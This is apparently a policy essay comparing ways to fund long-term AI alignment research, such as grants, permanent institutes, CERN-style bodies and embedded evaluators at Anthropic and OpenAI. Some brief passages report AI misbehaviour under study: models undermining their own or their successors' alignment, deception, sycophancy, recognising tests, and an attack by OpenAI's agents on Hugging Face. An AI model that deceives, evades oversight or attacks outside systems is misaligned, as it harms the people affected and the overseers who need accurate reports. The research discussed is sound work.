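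The drawback is that Canada depends on the larger partner. UK AISI now considers a second round in 2026 unlikely, and Canada cannot restart the programme with C$1m. When the two countries renewed their wider partnership in October, they agreed to exchange information on evaluation methods and explore exchanging staff. The statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), includes no new money for research.

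Singapore used its position between larger powers to influence which problems other countries work on. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which resulted from the meeting and appeared the following month, divides technical safety research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them after deployment.

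The document also identifies research that competitors have reasons to share. Airlines and aircraft makers exchange information about accidents because a crash can damage confidence in the whole industry. Similarly, two governments that distrust each other could both use a reliable way to check whether an AI developer is keeping to an agreed limit. They have less reason to share research that also makes AI systems more capable.

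The Consensus came with no funding, and its list is so broad that most safety researchers could find their own subject in it. It would therefore give little help to a funder choosing between interpretability and agent theory. It would be more useful for planning joint work between American and Chinese researchers, because people from both countries have already agreed on problems they could study together.

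## Which institutional designs suit long-horizon safety research

A ten-year research programme needs a funder that stays interested in the question for that long. NIST and the Department of Energy laboratories are permanent, but they do very little alignment research. UK AISI and ARIA do much more, but UK AISI's grants usually last two years at most, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme will end after about three and a half years.

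### The seven cases compared

| Case | Who chooses the problems | Length of funding | Size | Access to frontier models | Computing power | Freedom to publish | When politics or leaders changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Researchers, within a theme | Three to four years | $20m planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Open-weight models only | Shared service (NDIF) | Full | Leaders proposed cutting computer scientists' AI money by 17% |
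| NIST | Staff, within duties set by government | Permanent, with annual budgets | $10m a year for US CAISI | By agreement with companies | Limited by its budget | Restricted for frontier models since June 2026 | Two new names and a shift towards security |
| Energy laboratories | The department, with some choice for laboratory directors | Permanent, but most Genesis awards last nine months | Up to $430m for Genesis projects, almost none on alignment | Some, through partnerships | Among the largest in the world | Full for open research, limited for weapons work | AI for science became the priority |
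| AI Forge | AI companies and defence agencies | 12 months | Up to $1.5m per project | Offered to chosen teams | Provided on top of the grant | Full | Too new to judge, but a second agenda followed within months |
| UK AISI | Staff, then applicants within the staff's agenda | Up to two years for most grants | £27m for the Alignment Project | Priority access by agreement | Substantial, plus credits for grant winners | Depends on the project and funder | Leading theorists left, and a second round became unlikely |
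| ARIA | One programme director | About three and a half years | £59m | No special access announced | Less than planned | Open-source tools | The programme moved to cybersecurity |
| Other governments | Varies | One year (CIFAR) to five and a half (Japan) | From C$100,000 grants to C$300m for LawZero | Rare, though the EU can demand it | LawZero will have its own system | Usually full | Canada's institute outlasted a prime minister |

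None of these bodies combines long-term funding, access to the newest models and full freedom to publish. How much alignment research a call for proposals produces seems to depend more on its wording than on the length of the grants. UK AISI asked for alignment research and got it, while the NSF let applicants define safety themselves and mostly got work on robots and vehicles.

Legal protection for an institution does little to protect a particular research subject within it. Politicians and new leaders have not closed any of these institutions, but they have often changed what the staff work on. ARIA, for example, cancelled its largest planned award after only a few conversations, even though ministers cannot dissolve the agency before 2032.

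### Funding people instead of projects

Economists have tried to measure whether longer and freer funding leads to better science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity that funds individual biologists rather than particular projects. At the time of the study, it appointed them for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first renewal. Scientists who lost their appointments received about two years of reduced funding to help them adjust. The usual alternative was a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which covered a project described in advance, lasted three to five years, and was hard to renew after a failure.

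The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The economists gave more weight to those prizewinners whose records made them look like Hughes candidates. They then calculated

effect = (Hughes after − Hughes before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Hughes scientists went from one outstanding paper every five years to three, while similar scientists without the appointment went from one to two. The appointment would get credit for one of the two extra papers, because the other would probably have been written anyway.

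Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also changed subjects in ways that suggested they were exploring new ideas. They had 35% more flops, meaning papers that, after adjusting for age, were cited less than anything they had published before the appointment.

The economists saw the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But flops rose about as much as total output, so they made up roughly the same share of papers, which weakens this evidence. Still, if Hughes had simply picked people whose work was about to improve, that share should have fallen.

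The study cannot rule out selection altogether, because the Hughes reviewers may have noticed promise that did not show in a publication record. It also cannot separate the effect of freedom from those of money and prestige, though another study gives some reason to doubt that money explains most of the difference. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed out. A grant worth about $1.7m led to only one more paper over five years, an increase of 7%, partly because the unsuccessful applicants found other funding.

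*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment that isolated the effect of incentives. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. The stand started in a mediocre location, and players could look for a better one at the risk of losing money for a while. Among players who received a share of the profit from every round, 40% ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those who received a share of only the last ten rounds' profits. The threat of early dismissal made people explore less.

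The lemonade-stand experiment and the Hughes study both favour judging exploratory research late and leniently. The Genesis Mission does the opposite when it decides after six months whether a team may compete for a longer award. Both studies examined settings unlike alignment, however. Running a lemonade stand is very different from working out what it means for a machine to have a goal, and the Hughes scientists were already among the best young biologists in America. Alignment has fewer people with such records, and citations may be a poor guide to which of its ideas will matter.

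### What a treaty secures at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known example of public research planned over decades. Twelve European states founded it under a treaty that took effect in 1954. Member states share control and pay in proportion to their national income. The treaty bars military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. It started in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States had begun a larger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2bn had been spent and more than 20 km of tunnel dug. Both projects went over budget. Congress alone could end the American project in an annual vote, while a European government that wanted to stop paying had to contend with the other members.

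Even so, the treaty could not guarantee the money. Spain left CERN in 1969 and did not return until 1983. Germany, which was paying for reunification, won a cut in contributions in 1996, and CERN had to borrow to keep the collider on schedule. Stable funding also couldn't guarantee the results physicists hoped for. Many expected the collider to find new particles beyond the Higgs boson, but so far it has found none of the kinds they had predicted.

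### A "CERN for AI"

People use this phrase for very different proposals. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used it in 2025 for a €20bn plan for large computing centres, which would mainly help European companies and scientists build AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an international body that alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

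The proposal closest to alignment research is the "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues. It would bring leading researchers together and give them large computers and access to companies' advanced models. Ho and colleagues foresaw that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could influence the models directly, and that the companies might be unwilling to share those models.

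CERN's members share a collider because none of them could easily afford one alone, and because its discoveries can't be sold. The second condition doesn't hold for frontier AI, whose developers are rivals with valuable secrets. AI chips also fall behind within a few years, whereas the tunnel that houses the Large Hadron Collider dates from the 1980s.

A public laboratory could avoid depending on companies by training its own frontier model. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that a European institution of this kind would cost €30–35bn in its first three years, several times what CERN spends. The laboratory's researchers would have complete access to the model and its training data. But to keep that access useful, the laboratory would have to keep up with the companies, which would make it another competitor in the race to build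 more capable AI.

A cheaper version would build no frontier models. It would keep companies' models on secure computers and let visiting researchers run approved experiments, as astronomers do with a shared telescope. A treaty could require member governments to obtain access from companies in their countries, but without the United States it would cover few of the most capable models. The treaty would also take time to negotiate. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, eight years after Louis de Broglie proposed a European physics laboratory.

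### NSF X-Labs

NSF is trying to give researchers more stability without a treaty. In May 2026 it announced $1.5bn over ten years for X-Labs, independent organisations that bring together researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. NSF says they will have full-time teams and "operational autonomy" and will receive money as they reach milestones. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, they should work on problems that ordinary university and industry laboratories lack incentives to pursue. Much of foundational alignment research fits that description.

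Alignment is not among NSF's subjects so far. The first two were quantum systems and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. In September NSF completed the 2026 list by adding AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

According to EverGlade's *Understanding NSF's X-Labs Initiative*, the first awards are worth up to $1.5m over nine to 12 months. Successful teams could then receive up to $50m a year. The average annual budget of $150m would fund three laboratories at that maximum. R&D World pointed out that the NSF had not yet written the criteria for the larger awards when proposals on quantum systems were coming due in July.

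Milestones suit some kinds of alignment research better than others. A team building a system for examining very large models could promise to support a certain number of weights by a certain date, but a team looking for a definition of a feature can't sensibly promise to find one by a deadline. Its milestones would have to include negative results, such as a proof that a popular definition allows contradictory explanations.

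### Institutes led by researchers

Several groups have set up their own institutions rather than wait for a government to create a suitable one. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August 2026. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team. Goldwasser shared a Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and advises the Alignment Project.

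RESI wants to bring to AI safety the kind of precise definitions and proofs that its founders' field, cryptography, developed for secret messages. For centuries, people invented codes, others broke them, and the inventors patched the weaknesses. In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali precisely defined a secure code as one where seeing the encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learn anything about its contents beyond the length. Cryptographers could then prove that a code met this definition if a particular mathematical problem was hard, instead of having to try every possible attack.

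The institute hopes to find similar definitions for AI, mechanisms that satisfy them, and proofs of what cannot be achieved. It also hopes to learn whether guarantees for separate parts still hold when models, tools and people work together. Like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, this approach aims for safety by design and has the same difficulty with specifications. Cryptographers could define secrecy without knowing what a message meant, but whether an AI system's advice is honest or harmful depends on what the advice means.

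A second institute took a similar approach to speed. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Jacob Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. It will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible. Bypassing review makes sense while the field is moving fast, but the institute will need another way to catch mistakes in long arguments.

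In such institutes, people who understand the subject choose the problems without having to persuade a ministry or a panel from neighbouring fields. But the arrangement depends heavily on its founders, and it is too early to know what would happen if they left or ran out of donors. A government could support such an institute with a ten-year core grant, reviewed in year five, and let the researchers choose the problems.

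### Who controls access to the models

Open-weight models give researchers the most freedom. The developer cannot withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded or stop them from publishing what they find. Researchers can also repeat one another's experiments, which is rarely possible with a closed model that its developer updates or retires. However, open models are usually less capable than frontier models, which matters most for studying behaviour that grows with capability, such as recognising when it is being tested.

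Companies have understandable reasons for keeping the newest models closed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that stolen weights could endanger national security. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private.

AI companies' agreements with governments give UK AISI and US CAISI access to closed models, sometimes before release. The companies can decline to renew these agreements, and governments can withhold the results, as the Trump administration reportedly did when it halted US CAISI's publications.

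In autumn 2026 companies began inviting outside evaluators to work in their offices. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was starting to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

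Their first results showed that such access can reveal details missing from public statements. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company privately put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to two.

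Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one.

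OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months in OpenAI's offices investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The question about successors is an applied version of agent theory's successor problem.

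Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about that model, which go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

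| Arrangement | What researchers can examine | Who can withhold findings |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight research | Everything inside a released model, but rarely its training data | Nobody |
| Government agreements | New models, sometimes before release | The government |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee can | Anthropic, by redaction |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence from training, testing and internal use | OpenAI, by redaction or by declining to confirm employees' statements |
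| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, transcripts and alignment tests | OpenAI, by redaction and by a ban on results about internal-only models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

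Embedded evaluation also leaves little room for long-term research. Six weeks may be enough to find a flaw in a test, but a theory of why tests fail could take years and require access to many generations of models. A public funder could negotiate longer access and let researchers choose their own questions. The agreement could specify what a company may redact, such as weights and training methods, and provide for an arbitrator to settle disputes. At OpenAI, Transluce's final appeal is instead to a committee of the foundation that controls the company.

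The source of funding is another weakness. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Every large developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators.

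### Would a ten-year programme finish in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which moved away from agent theory for lack of time, now says the alignment problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build superintelligence. Most of the staff who worked on METR's assessment judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which makes MIRI's worry more concrete.

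A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. If h is the chance that AI capable of making the research irrelevant arrives in any given year, then

P(a programme of T years finishes first) = (1 − h)ᵀ.

If h is 20%, a three-year programme has a 51% chance of finishing first and a ten-year programme has an 11% chance. The ten-year programme's results would need to be almost five times as valuable to make it the better choice.

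But nobody knows h. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that h is 30% or 3%. The average is 16.5%, and using that figure gives the ten-year programme a 16% chance. The correct calculation averages the two outcomes instead:

½ × 0.7¹⁰ + ½ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

The programme has a 38% chance of success, almost all of it from the possibility that AI progress will be slow. A funder who is unsure about the timing should therefore support some long-term research, even if advanced AI seems quite likely to arrive early.

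The calculation also assumes that the research is worthless until it is finished. RESI argues that definitions and impossibility results can help with current systems before then. This is plausible for evaluation science, where NIST's statistical work is already useful, but less plausible for the successor problem, where a partial answer may not be enough for a developer to decide which system to trust.

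Governments could also try to gain more time for this research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. If states agreed to this, they would need people who could tell them when it was safe to resume, and such people would be hard to find if the field had lost its theorists several years earlier.

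### Could AI systems do the research?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A funder might reasonably ask why it should pay a person for ten years to do work that an agent may soon do much faster.

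The agents had a great advantage because someone had already chosen the failures and decided how to measure them. Choosing what to study seems much harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

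Small differences in judgement add up when there are many ideas to choose from. In a knockout contest between 16 proposals, the best one has to win four comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time, it wins the contest with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. At 77% accuracy, it wins 35% of the time. A random draw would pick it 6% of the time. Agents can produce proposals far faster than people, so the ability to recognise a good one becomes more valuable.

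Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, since the experts may be wrong and they disagree with each other 23% of the time. A model could in principle score badly because it favoured ideas the field underrated. But that claim would need support from some successful research, and low scores alone are no reason to believe it.

If agents can reduce any failure that has a good test, public funders should put more money into tests and into people who can tell whether a passing score is misleading. Funders should also let researchers change their plans as tools improve. A researcher with a seven-year appointment can hand routine experiments to agents as soon as the agents are good enough, while a project grant may commit her to spending three years on those experiments herself. People will still have to decide when to trust alignment research done by a system whose own alignment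 is in doubt.

### Could philanthropists do it better?

Philanthropists already pay for much of this research and can act quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $160m to Resolution, which its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Schmidt Sciences awarded more than $10m to 27 projects within months of announcing its AI safety programme. The best evidence for long, flexible funding also comes from a charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which was founded by a private businessman and is funded by an endowment.

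Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is concerned that philanthropists fund most AI safety work while companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter. "Philanthropy is very important for AI safety right now," he says in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, which announced a donor's gift to support his safety work.

The donors' money may also depend on the companies under scrutiny. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. If a hypothetical foundation held 60% of its wealth in AI shares and spent a fixed fraction of its total wealth each year, its spending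 would fall by 30% if those shares lost half their value. An investigation that uncovered a serious danger could itself cause such a fall.

None of this is a reason to turn the money down. Tax revenue also rises and falls, and politicians also have interests in AI companies' success. A field with several independent funders is safer than one with a single patron, whether public or private. Unlike donors, governments can require access to models by law. They can also create permanent posts whose holders don't have to seek renewed funding from a foundation every few years.

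### Matching designs to the problems

Agent theory needs time and good people far more than equipment. The Hughes approach suits it because it offers seven-year appointments, a lenient first review, and two years' notice before the money stops. At $500,000 a year each, including students and computing, 20 theorists would cost $10m a year, about what Safe Learning-Enabled Systems cost. The NSF could fund them at universities or at institutes such as RESI. Because each appointment would fund a person rather than a project, a theorist who decided that the successor problem was hopeless could move to a better one without losing her job. Selection would be harder than funding, because a panel drawn only from established fields would probably favour established methods. At least some places should therefore go to candidates whom one knowledgeable selector strongly supports.

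Interpretability research most needs shared equipment that outlasts individual grants. The National Deep Inference Fabric provides some of this, but its current award ends in 2028. A ten-year commitment would let it keep experienced engineers and replace its models regularly. An Energy Department laboratory could run a similar, secure facility for closed models, if companies agreed or the law required it. University groups could develop their methods on small models, where they can list every possible explanation, then apply for time on the large ones. Like CERN, this arrangement would combine a permanent facility with visiting researchers, but it would not require years of treaty negotiations.

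Evaluation science belongs in a permanent measurement institute, in a group with its own budget and no responsibility for urgent tests. If US CAISI received the $100m a year that Representative Obernolte thinks it needs, a fifth of that would support a substantial research group. The group would need a legal right to examine new models and to publish its methods and error rates. It could learn a great deal from embedded evaluators, who see how companies' tests work in practice, and could give those evaluators better methods. It would also have to be free to say that a government test did not measure what officials thought it did.
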